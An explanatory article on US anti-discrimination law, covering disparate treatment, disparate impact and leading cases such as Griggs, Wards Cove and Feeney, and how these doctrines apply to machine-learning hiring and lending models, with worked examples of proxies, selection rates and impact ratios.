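# US anti-discrimination law and outcome-based fair machine learning: disparate treatment, disparate impact and quotas

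## The statutes, the two kinds of discrimination and how a model makes decisions

United States anti-discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, lenders, schools and government bodies from disadvantaging people because of race, sex, religion, national origin, age and similar traits, called protected attributes. Courts distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes one group and lacks sufficient justification. The law also restricts quotas, which are fixed numbers or shares of places reserved for members of a group.

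Fair machine learning is a field of computer science that studies how software that learns from past data can discriminate in decisions such as whom to interview or whose loan to approve. Much of the field uses outcome-based fairness, which defines a fair system by a relation between group statistics, for instance that the system should select the same share of women as of men. Satisfying such a definition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be lawful. If an employer equalizes a hiring model's selection rates for two racial groups by scoring applicants differently according to race, the adjustment may itself be disparate treatment.

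### Which law covers what

US federal law has no general ban on discrimination. Congress legislated one sector at a time. According to the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, it chose jobs, housing, credit and schooling because they shape people's lives and all had a history of deliberate exclusion. The limits of congressional power also shaped the statutes. The employment and credit statutes are based on the power to regulate interstate commerce. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is based on the power to attach conditions to federal money, so it binds only organisations that accept such money. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment restrains government but not private employers and lenders, which are covered by the statutes instead.

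Three federal agencies do much of the enforcement and rule-writing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) deals with employment, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) with housing, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) with credit.

| Law | Whom it binds | Protected attributes | Who can sue | Basis for disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause | Government bodies | Race, sex and some others | People whom the government has harmed | None; intent only |
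| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | Employers, employment agencies, unions | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Workers and applicants, after a complaint to the EEOC; the federal government | Court decision (1971), then statutory text (1991) |
| Title VI of the same Act (1964) | Organisations that receive federal funds | Race, colour, national origin | Individuals, for intentional discrimination only; agencies can enforce funding conditions | Agency regulations only, several now rescinded |
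| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (1967) | Employers, employment agencies, unions | Age, from 40 upwards | Workers and applicants, after a complaint to the EEOC; the EEOC | Court decisions and regulation |
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Sellers, landlords, advertisers and lenders in housing | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, family status | Individuals; the federal government | Court decisions, including the Supreme Court's in 2015, and regulation |
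| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Banks, card companies, shops and others that give credit | Race, sex, age, national origin, marital status, receipt of public assistance and others | Credit applicants; federal agencies | Court decisions and, until 2026, regulation |

The statutes have gaps in coverage. For example, ride-hailing companies can fall outside Title VII when they drop drivers over low passenger ratings, even though passengers' prejudice may have lowered those ratings.

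Of the six laws, only Title VII now sets out disparate-impact liability in its own text. The Supreme Court first read it into the statute in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress codified it twenty years later. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) explains that for age, housing and credit, this liability came from court opinions and agency regulations. The Americans with Disabilities Act explicitly bars certain criteria that have a discriminatory effect, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act explicitly rules out disparate-impact claims. Most of the argument concerns statutes in which Congress neither explicitly barred discriminatory effects nor ruled out disparate-impact claims.

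That argument depends on a few words. *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy coalition, points to a clause of Title VII about classifying employees in ways that "otherwise adversely affect" their status. The age discrimination act repeats the clause, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making housing "unavailable". These phrases describe consequences. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, instead stresses that Title VII prohibits discrimination "because of" a trait, and takes that phrase to refer to the reason for an action. "Otherwise adversely affect" and "because of" appear in the same clause of Title VII, so the original wording gave each side some support.

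In credit law, the dispute is over the phrase "on the basis of". On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B, its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21. The rule also states that the Act does not recognise disparate impact, which the Bureau had never said before, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026). The old test dated from 1977, and its wording, reproduced by the National Consumer Law Center, relied on the Act's legislative history. The CFPB treats that as a weakness because the statute does not mention effects. Advocacy groups and companies have sued to overturn the rule, arguing that "on the basis of" is effects-based language and covers more than intentional discrimination (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

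Disparate-impact liability has a firmer legal basis in housing than in credit. HUD issued a disparate-impact regulation in 2013, and in 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims (the case is summarised by NCSHA, the association of state housing finance agencies). In January, HUD (2026) proposed removing its regulations and leaving the question to the courts, which were already bound by that ruling. The Supreme Court has never decided the same question for credit, so changing the regulation there unsettles the law more.

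Title VI offers the weakest protection against disparate impact. A federal department issued a rule in 1964 against methods of administration with discriminatory effects, and other agencies adopted similar rules. The Supreme Court later held that the statute's central provision covers only intentional discrimination, which barred private disparate-impact suits, but it did not decide whether agencies could keep their effects rules. Agencies have since begun to rescind them, including the Justice Department in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced the same step in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). A student harmed by a neutral school policy cannot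 bring a private Title VI suit over its effects, and now has fewer agencies to turn to.

Discriminatory effects alone have never been enough to violate the Equal Protection Clause. In a 1979 case that the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, the Supreme Court wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees "equal laws, not equal results". Effects may still be evidence of a discriminatory purpose. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the Court agreed in October 2026 to decide whether a group challenging a race-neutral admissions policy must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

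### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment is close to what most people mean by discrimination. A manager who rejects a candidate because she is a woman commits it, and so does one who rejects a man because he is a man, since Title VII protects "any individual". Liability depends on the reason for the decision. The decision-maker need not be hostile, and good intentions are not generally an excuse. The constitutional limits on race-based decisions, for example, apply even when a government means to help a disadvantaged group. Title VII does allow an employer to hire by religion, sex or national origin where the trait is a genuine qualification for the job, but that exception, as printed in the U.S. Code, does not list race. Decision-makers seldom announce an unlawful reason, so courts have developed rules for inferring one from the circumstances.

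Disparate impact concerns practices that apply to everyone but are, as the Supreme Court put it in *Griggs*, "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employer who requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall. The rule does not mention sex, yet it excludes far more women than men. Under the courts' established reading, the applicants need not prove that the employer intended this. The disparity alone does not make the rule unlawful, however. Courts use a three-step test to decide whether the employer's need for the rule justifies it.

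People disagree about why the law should care about unintended effects. One view is that effects expose hidden motives. The company in *Griggs* introduced its aptitude tests on the day Title VII took effect, which makes an innocent explanation hard to believe. Another view is that the law should address past injustice. Black applicants did worse on the tests partly because the state had given them worse schools, and a test unrelated to the work carried that disadvantage into employment. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* finds both ideas in the doctrine but describes the concern with past injustice as having faded over the years. An employer with a plausible innocent reason for a practice is unlikely to be liable if disparate impact is only a device for catching concealed intent, but may have to change the practice if disparate impact also exists to remove needless barriers.

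### How a learned model decides

An employer could write a hiring rule by hand, such as "reject anyone without a degree". A learned model instead derives its rule from examples, called the training data. Suppose the employer has records of 5,000 past employees. Each record contains features, which are the facts the model may use (years of experience, a test score and qualifications). It also contains a target variable, which is what the model should learn to predict. The employer wants to know who will do the job well, but the records don't measure that directly. It has to choose a recorded substitute, perhaps whether a supervisor rated the person four or five out of five after the first year.

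A learning algorithm then looks for a formula that turns features into good predictions of the target. It starts with arbitrary weights, compares the resulting predictions with what actually happened, changes the weights a little to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. In a simple model with two features, the result could look like this:

z = −4 + 0.3 × (years of experience) + 0.05 × (test score)

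score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts z into a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that the person would earn a good rating. An applicant with five years of experience and 70 points on the test has z = 1.0 and a score of about 0.73. An applicant with two years and 60 points has z = −0.4 and a score of about 0.40. To turn these scores into decisions, the employer must set a threshold. At 0.6, only the first applicant goes through, and at 0.8, neither does.

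Larger models work the same way but combine features using millions or billions of weights. These models are opaque, meaning that no one can tell the reasons for a decision by examining the model's design or weights. A simple model is just as opaque to an applicant if its owner keeps the formula secret.

People make choices at every stage, and each choice can shift the results for a group. If supervisors rated women more harshly than men for equal work, a model trained on the ratings will learn to predict harsher ratings for women. If the firm hired few people from some group, the model has few examples of how its members perform. Leaving the protected attribute out of the features does not solve these problems, because other features may act as proxies for it, as a postcode can for race or a gap in employment for sex. An algorithm that only minimises error will use these proxies wherever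 they improve its predictions.

### Fairness of process and fairness of outcome

Judging fairness by process means asking what information the decision-maker used, why they used it, and whether the same rules applied to everyone. Judging it by outcome means comparing results across groups. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. An employer who hires 30% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants by separate lotteries achieves equal outcomes, but the process has no connection to the job. If an employer instead marks a relevant exam without knowing the candidates' sex, the process is fair in many respects, even if men pass at twice the rate of women.

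US anti-discrimination law focuses more on process than on outcomes. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* points this out to readers used to statistical definitions of fairness and offers several reasons for it. The statutes responded to blatant refusals of opportunity, which were visible without statistics. Courts define discrimination partly through the procedure for proving it. Legislators can agree on a fair procedure more easily than on the right distribution of jobs. And workplaces differ in ways that a single numerical criterion misses. Disparate impact is closer to how computer scientists think about fairness, because a claim begins by comparing group outcomes, but courts then return to process by asking what the practice is for and whether the employer could have used another. The chapter argues that work on algorithmic fairness should not stop at legal compliance,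 so there may still be moral reasons to care about outcomes that the law tolerates.

### A worked example

An employer uses a model to choose among 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The model does not take group membership as an input, and the employer applies the same threshold to everyone. 300 of the applicants in group A and 120 of those in group B would do the job well.

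| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Would do the job well | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| Selected | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| Selected, would do it well | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Selected, would not do it well | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Rejected, would do it well | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Rejected, would not do it well | 240 | 260 | 500 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 20% | 32% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable decision. For group A it is 240 out of 600, or 40%, and for group B it is 80 out of 400, or 20%.

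A real employer would never see the whole table. It can work out the selection rates when it makes the decisions, because it knows who applied and whom the model selected. A year later it will also know how the 320 people it hired have performed, or at least how their supervisors rated them. It learns nothing about how the 680 people it turned away would have performed, so it cannot count the 180 who would have done the job well.

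## How courts decide that a decision was made because of race or sex

A claim of disparate treatment depends on the reason for a decision. The selection rates in the worked example, 40% for group A and 20% for group B, do not show why the model rejected any particular applicant. Sometimes an employer's rule or remark openly refers to race or sex. More often, a court has to infer the reason from the employer's behavior or from statistics on many decisions. Judges developed these methods for human decision-makers, and some suit software better than others.

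### Explicit classifications and direct evidence

A policy that names the protected attribute is an express classification. *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* (Harned and Wallach, 2020) calls this the clearest form of direct evidence, which is evidence that establishes intent without inference. The plaintiff (the person suing) has to prove intent, and can do so with the policy itself.

Accurate statistics do not excuse such a policy. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city utility made women contribute 14.84% more than men to their pensions, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. The statute protects individuals, so the utility could not charge one woman more because women as a class live longer. Many women die earlier than the average man, and they had paid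 the higher rate without drawing a longer pension. In a later case, *Arizona v. Norris*, the Court applied the same rule to plans that took equal contributions but paid women smaller monthly pensions (Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion, printed in Education Week, 1983).

A remark can also be direct evidence if it relates to the decision. If a manager says during a promotion round that she doesn't want another woman on the team, a woman who is denied the promotion has strong evidence of discrimination. A derogatory comment unrelated to the decision is not direct evidence, but a court may still weigh it with the other evidence.

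### Inferring the reason from the circumstances

Without such evidence, courts often use a three-step sequence from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973):

1. The plaintiff makes a prima facie case, which is a basic showing that allows the claim to go forward. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) lists four elements: the plaintiff has a protected trait, suffered an adverse decision, was otherwise qualified, and saw someone without the trait receive better treatment.
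2. The employer states a lawful reason for the decision. It does not have to persuade the court that the reason is true, but the reason must be reasonably specific. Harned and Wallach report that "best qualified" is too vague, whereas comparable work experience or seniority would do.
3. The plaintiff tries to show that the stated reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for discrimination. Useful evidence includes contradictions in the employer's account, a departure from its own hiring policy, or signs that it invented the reason afterwards.

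The plaintiff carries the burden of persuasion throughout. If the court disbelieves the employer, it may conclude that the employer discriminated, but it doesn't have to.

In *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups can use this sequence on the same terms as everyone else. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for the Ohio agency that runs the state's juvenile prisons. In 2019 she applied for a management job, which the agency gave to a lesbian woman. The agency then demoted Ames and put a gay man in her old post. She sued under Title VII, whose ban on sex discrimination also covers sexual orientation. The appeals court thought her prima facie case would ordinarily have been easy to make, but it ruled against her because, as a member of a majority group, she also had to show "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency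 was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. Statistics or evidence that a gay person had made the decision might have met that requirement.

All nine justices rejected the extra requirement. Title VII protects "any individual", and the Court had already held in 1976 that it protects white employees by the same standards as Black employees. The justices did not decide whether Ohio had discriminated against Ames, and sent her case back to the lower courts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling removes an obstacle at the start of such cases in five federal circuits but does not make majority-group plaintiffs more likely to win at trial. A man who believes a hiring model scored him lower because he is a man now faces the same legal test in every circuit as a woman who believes it scored her lower because she is a woman.

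Some judges want to abandon *McDonnell Douglas*. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote in *Ames* that the framework has no basis in the text of Title VII. Judges devised it to assess evidence at trial, but now use it mainly at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether a case needs a trial. Thomas also objects that it does not account for employers with mixed motives. In December 2025 the Court turned down a petition questioning the framework (SCOTUSblog, *Huber v. Westar Foods, Inc*), and in October 2026 it declined another invitation to revisit it (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*). Courts therefore still use the framework, including in cases about age, disability and housing.

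### Mixed motives and patterns of decisions

An employer may reject someone partly because of her sex and partly because of a weak reference. Under section 703(m) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, the plaintiff establishes a violation by showing that the protected attribute was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also played a part. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can order it to stop the practice and pay the plaintiff's legal fees, but cannot award damages or make it hire her. The Supreme Court held in *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003) that circumstantial evidence is enough for such a claim.

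The age discrimination act contains no such clause. A plaintiff suing under it must prove that age was a but-for cause, meaning that the employer would have decided differently if the plaintiff had been a different age. Title VII plaintiffs can also prove but-for causation, and in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) the Supreme Court described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. A decision can have several but-for causes.

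Statistics can prove that discrimination was an employer's regular practice, though they seldom prove one person's case. The leading example is *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case the federal government brought against a trucking company. In 1971 Black workers made up 5% of the company's 6,472 employees but held only 8 of its 1,828 long-distance driving jobs, and the company had hired all eight after the lawsuit began. The government supported these figures with testimony about more than 40 specific incidents. Once a court finds such a practice, it presumes that the practice harmed the individual applicants, and the employer must show a lawful reason for rejecting each one. Both the government and groups of workers in class actions use this method.

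### Acting "because of" an effect or "in spite of" it

Sometimes the rule is neutral and the dispute is over whether it was adopted to exclude a group. The leading case is the Supreme Court's constitutional decision in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above every non-veteran. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, had the third-highest score in a 1973 examination, but the state placed her behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had scored lower. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. A lower court decided that the consequences for women were too inevitable to be unintended.

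The Supreme Court disagreed. The legislators must have known that most veterans were men, but knowledge did not amount to a discriminatory purpose. That would have required them to choose the rule at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. The Court accepted that an inevitable effect can support a strong inference of purpose, but found the inference rebutted here because the preference had an obvious innocent aim, to reward military service, and also disadvantaged large numbers of men who had never served.

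Courts look for a hidden purpose using factors from *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a dispute over a suburb's refusal to rezone land for housing. They consider how heavily the decision falls on one group, the events leading up to it, any departures from normal procedure, and what the decision-makers said at the time. The plaintiffs in *Arlington Heights* lost because the suburb had applied an existing, neutral zoning policy.

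Officials' purpose is also at issue in a case about admissions to selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, which the Supreme Court agreed to hear in October 2026. According to ABC News, the share of Asian American students fell after the district began to consider poverty levels at applicants' previous schools. Under a later version of the policy, students from affluent schools need higher test scores to enter an admissions lottery. The appeals court dismissed the parents' claim because Asian American students' share of places was still higher than their share of applicants. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, objects that this approach protects a policy even when officials adopted it to reduce a group's numbers. Somin's wife represented the plaintiffs in a similar case. The district calls its policy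 a colourblind lottery. The ruling will matter to any public body that adjusts a neutral formula to get the racial shares it wants.

### When the attribute is an input

These tests are easiest to apply to a model that uses the protected attribute directly. Suppose the hiring formula from the previous section had one more term:

z = −4 + 0.3 × (years of experience) + 0.05 × (test score) − 0.5 × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man)

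A man with five years of experience and 70 points on the test still scores 0.73, while a woman with the same record scores 0.62. If the employer sets the threshold at 0.7, it interviews him and rejects her. Changing only her sex would reverse the result, so sex is a but-for cause of the rejection. The formula also expressly classifies applicants by sex. After *Manhart*, the employer cannot defend it by arguing that the algorithm found the −0.5 in accurate records of past ratings.

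A woman with two years of experience and 60 points scores 0.29, and a man with the same record scores 0.40. Both fail. She could sue under section 703(m) and argue that sex was a motivating factor because it lowered her score. The employer could then show that it would have rejected her anyway, which would leave her with a court order against the formula but no damages.

Outsiders can sometimes detect such an input by testing the system with pairs of people who differ only in the attribute. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment in which Datta and colleagues created 1,000 fresh browser sessions and randomly set the gender in Google's ad settings to male or female. All the sessions visited the same employment websites, and the researchers then collected the ads Google served on a news site. An ad for a career-change service appeared 1,816 times to the male group and 311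 times to the female group. Because gender was assigned at random, the setting is the likely cause of the difference. The researchers could not tell from the counts whether an advertiser asked for male viewers or Google's software learned to show the ad to men more often. A court would want to know which happened before deciding who intended what.

### When the attribute is missing

Removing race and sex from the data does not rule out disparate treatment, because an employer can deliberately choose a proxy for them. A manager who wants to hire fewer women, and who knows that women more often have gaps in their employment, could add "gap of a year or more" to the features. The formula would be neutral on its face, but this would still be ordinary disparate treatment because the manager's purpose would be the same as if he had used sex. The software only makes that purpose harder to spot.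 A plaintiff would look for evidence of it in emails about the choice of features, or in signs that the team never tested whether gaps mattered to the work.

Training can also lead a model to rely on a proxy that nobody chose. For example, an employer might have 1,000 women and 1,000 men who do equally good work, but biased supervisors who give good ratings to 60% of the men and only 40% of the women. Employment gaps do not themselves affect the ratings. The employer deletes sex from the records and trains a model to predict good ratings from employment gaps alone.

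| | Women (rated well) | Men (rated well) | Everyone (rated well) | Model's prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap in employment | 400 (160) | 50 (30) | 450 (190) | 42% |
| No gap | 600 (240) | 950 (570) | 1,550 (810) | 52% |

If new applicants resemble these employees and the employer sets the threshold at 50%, the model rejects everyone with a gap, which is 40% of the women and 5% of the men. The gap predicts poor ratings only because most people with one are women. If the employer had kept sex in the data, the model would have predicted 40% for every woman and 60% for every man, and rejected all the women. Deleting sex from the data therefore reduced the influence of the supervisors' bias but did not remove it. With more features that correlate with sex, the model could recover more of the deleted information.

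Harned and Wallach give a real example. In 2012 Xerox used a hiring system from the vendor Evolv, which withheld applicants' race from the system. One of the best predictors of how long someone would stay in the job was the distance from home to work. Distance could act as a proxy for race, so the company had to withhold that as well. Unlike the gap in the invented example, a long commute may itself lead people to quit. When a feature can be both a proxy and a genuine predictor, it is harder to say why the model relied on it.

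Several of the usual methods of proof also fail against learned proxies. Testing pairs of applicants who differ only in sex would find nothing wrong with the gap model, because sex is not one of its inputs. The tester could give the woman a gap and the man none, but the employer would reply that the two were no longer alike. The Stanford AI Lab post also notes that many of a person's characteristics develop after birth and may partly result from their sex or race, so holding them fixed can hide part of the effect. *McDonnell Douglas* doesn't help much either, because the employer would truthfully say that it rejected the woman for her gap, leaving no false explanation to expose. With a more complex model, the employer may be unable to give a specific reason. Even the figures of 40% and 5% would not prove a deliberate pattern of the kind in *Teamsters* if the formula fully explained them and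 nobody had designed it to exclude women.

### What computer scientists mean by disparate treatment

In law, disparate treatment depends on whether someone acted with discriminatory intent, and an algorithm has no intent of its own. Machine-learning papers often define it instead as using the protected attribute in making a decision. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, argue that this definition misreads the law. They call it "highly contestable" and doubt whether disparate treatment is a useful concept for the non-human parts of a system.

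The technical definition can miss discrimination and can also find it where there is none. Under this definition, the manager who picks employment gaps as a criterion in order to exclude women does not discriminate, because sex is not an input. Applied literally, the definition also covers a model that takes sex as an input but gives it a weight of zero, although such a model treats nobody differently. Xiang and Raji make a similar point about a rule that HUD proposed in 2019, which would have protected housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected attributes nor close proxies for them. They write that, statistically, the presence or absence of those variables does not show whether there is a causal connection.

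Harned and Wallach's argument about intent is less convincing when a model gives weight to the attribute. An algorithm may have no intent, but an employer that knowingly scores applicants by sex has adopted an express classification, and courts do not look for any further motive. Harned and Wallach themselves conclude that letting a system use race appears to violate Title VII even when the aim is to reduce bias, though the answer depends on how the developer uses it. Checking whether a model uses the attribute is therefore a sensible first step for an engineer assessing legal risk, but it does not replace asking who chose the features and why.

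### The dispute over unplanned proxies

The law is unsettled on whether an unplanned proxy can ever be disparate treatment. The argument that it can't starts from *Feeney*, where Massachusetts knew that its rule would exclude women and still had no discriminatory purpose. An employer that doesn't even know what its model has learned seems further from having one. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst similarly argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that, without demonstrable intent, disparate impact is the best legal hope for people harmed by data mining. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz wrote in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) that AI systems will produce proxy discrimination without anyone intending it, and they also classified it as a kind of disparate impact.

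The opposing argument starts from the text of Title VII, which forbids decisions "because of such individual's" sex and does not mention a state of mind. The utility in *Manhart* relied on a generalisation about women, without any hostility towards them. The gap model in effect does the same, since the gap has no predictive value apart from its link to sex. The Stanford AI Lab post acknowledges that a model can face a disparate-treatment claim even when it does not use protected attributes.

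The two sides disagree about whether "because of" refers to any cause of a decision or only to a person's reason for making it. Current doctrine favours the narrower reading. Thomas (2025), dissenting in *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, restated the settled rule that the plaintiff must prove intentional discrimination. *Manhart* supports the broader reading less than it first appears to, because the utility knew each employee's sex and charged employees according to it. *Bostock* adds little support, because changing a woman's sex while leaving her employment gap in place would not change the model's decision.

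The position may change once the employer learns of the effect. *Feeney* covers a decision-maker who "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action, so keeping a model after an audit is a new decision with its own reason. An employer that keeps the gap feature because it believes gaps matter to the work is acting in spite of the effect. If the employer's own tests show that the feature is useless and it still refuses to remove the feature, a court could infer that it wants the effect. The Stanford AI Lab post goes further and suggests that building a hiring model on a language model with known stereotypes could be direct evidence of motive. That is hard to reconcile with *Feeney*, under which knowing about an effect is not enough to show purpose.

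Classifying a decision as intentional discrimination matters because, under Title VII, an employer cannot defend such discrimination by pleading business necessity, and only its victims can recover compensatory and punitive damages. If an unplanned proxy counts only as disparate impact, the employer can defend the model by showing that it is job-related. In credit, the CFPB now denies that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognises disparate impact, so a borrower rejected because of such a proxy might have no claim under that statute.

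## How a neutral practice becomes unlawful because of its effects

A person harmed by an unplanned proxy usually has to rely on disparate impact. Under Title VII, an employer is liable if its practice causes a disparity and it either cannot justify the practice or refuses a workable alternative that would exclude fewer members of the group. If the employer can justify the practice and no such alternative exists, the practice is lawful, however large the disparity.

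### Griggs v. Duke Power Co.

Until 1965 the Duke Power Company confined Black workers at its power station in Draper, North Carolina, to the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. When the company dropped that policy, it required a high school diploma to transfer out of the Labor Department, and it soon required new employees to pass two aptitude tests as well. In September 1965 it began to let existing employees without a diploma qualify for transfer by passing two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

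The Duke Power plant had only 95 employees, 14 of them Black, and the evidence of disparity came from outside it. According to the opinion reprinted by FindLaw (2024), 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school by 1960, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate EEOC case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

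The company had never studied whether a diploma or a test score predicted good work at the plant. A vice president testified that it adopted the requirements because it judged that they would improve the workforce. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to perform well and win promotions in the departments where the rule now applied.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the workers in 1971. It left in place the lower courts' finding that Duke Power had no discriminatory purpose, and it noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. But the Court held that Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The employer therefore had to show that each requirement had "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". Duke Power pointed to section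 703(h), which permits professionally developed ability tests, but the Court accepted the EEOC's view that the section protects only job-related tests.

Chief Justice Burger also made clear that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified applicants because of their origins, and that employers could still use tests. If Duke Power had shown that its tests measured the ability to do the jobs, it could have kept them even though far fewer Black workers passed.

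### Wards Cove and the Civil Rights Act of 1991

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned companies that ran salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska each summer. Filipino and Alaska Native workers filled most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines. Better-paid jobs, such as engineer and bookkeeper, went mostly to white workers, whom the companies hired in winter through their offices in Washington and Oregon. The two groups slept in separate dormitories and ate in separate mess halls. In 1974 a group of nonwhite cannery workers sued, blaming the racial divide in jobs on nepotism, separate hiring channels and a preference for rehiring former staff, among other practices.

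The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the companies by five votes to four and sent the case back to the lower courts. The workers had compared two parts of the same workforce. At one cannery, nonwhite people made up 52% of the cannery workers but only about 17% of new hires for medical jobs and 15% for office jobs. The majority rejected this comparison because work on a canning line does not qualify anyone to be a doctor or an accountant. It said courts should generally compare the people in the disputed jobs with the qualified people in the relevant labour market. Justice White pointed out that the companies might have eliminated the disparity by no longer recruiting cannery workers through a largely nonwhite union, without changing how they filled the better jobs. He also feared that employers who had to defend every imbalance would adopt quotas to avoid being sued.

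The majority then made the rest of the claim harder to prove. Plaintiffs had to show which specific practice caused the disparity. Employers had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and plaintiffs then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Justice Blackmun objected in dissent that the cannery workers could not supply statistics for each practice, and that the ruling in effect immunised a segregated industry.

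Congress responded to *Wards Cove* two years later with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. One of the Act's stated purposes, reprinted in Open Casebook, was to codify "business necessity" and "job related" as the Supreme Court had used those terms in *Griggs* and its other decisions before *Wards Cove*. The Act added section 703(k) to Title VII, which reversed part of *Wards Cove* and kept part of it.

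| Question | *Wards Cove* (1989) | Section 703(k) (1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Which practice caused the disparity? | Plaintiff must prove it for each practice | The same, unless the elements of the process cannot be separated |
| Is the practice justified? | Employer offers evidence; plaintiff must disprove the justification | Employer must prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity |
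| Is there a better alternative? | Plaintiff must prove that an alternative is equally effective, taking account of cost | Plaintiff must prove it under the law as it stood the day before *Wards Cove* |

The Act did not overturn the ruling on labour-market comparisons, which courts still follow. It also did not help the cannery workers, because Congress included a clause that excluded cases filed before a certain date, and the clause fitted their case. The Office of Legal Counsel now disputes that disparate-impact liability is constitutional, but its opinion does not bind the courts.

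### Identifying the practice

The plaintiff must first demonstrate that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact", which under Title VII means producing evidence and persuading the court with it. Showing that the workforce is unbalanced is not enough. If an employer scores résumés with a model, then interviews people, then checks references, the plaintiff has to identify which stage causes the disparity. Most of the evidence is in the employer's records, which the plaintiff can demand before trial. An employer that proves a given stage did not cause the disparity does not have to justify that stage.

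The U.S. Code makes one exception, which lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff demonstrates that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". A panel that reads each file, discusses it and votes, without recording how much each factor counted, is a plausible case. A plaintiff challenging a hiring model that combines dozens of features into one score may not need the exception. The employer acts on the score, so the plaintiff can challenge its use as the particular practice without first identifying which feature caused the disparity.

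### Measuring the disparity

Title VII does not specify how large a disparity must be to count as a disparate impact. Courts and agencies rely mainly on the impact ratio, which shows how large the difference is, and on significance tests, which show whether chance could easily have produced it.

The best-known threshold for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines, but section 703(k) does not depend on them.

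In the hiring example from the first section, the employer selected 240 of 600 applicants from group A and 80 of 400 from group B:

impact ratio = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50

The ratio is well below 0.80. To reach four fifths of group A's rate, the employer would have had to select 32% of group B, or 128 people.

The significance test starts by supposing that every applicant had the same chance of selection, whatever their group. The best estimate of that chance is the overall selection rate. From it one can work out the standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that luck alone would typically produce:

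overall rate = (240 + 80) / 1,000 = 0.32

standard error = √[0.32 × 0.68 × (1/600 + 1/400)] ≈ 0.0301

gap in standard errors = (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.0301 ≈ 6.6

In *Castaneda v. Partida* and *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, both decided in 1977, the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as hard to attribute to chance. Chance would produce a gap of 6.6 standard deviations less than once in a billion times. Such a gap does not show that the employer discriminated, because a real difference in qualifications could also produce it.

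The two measures can disagree because only the significance test depends on the number of applicants.

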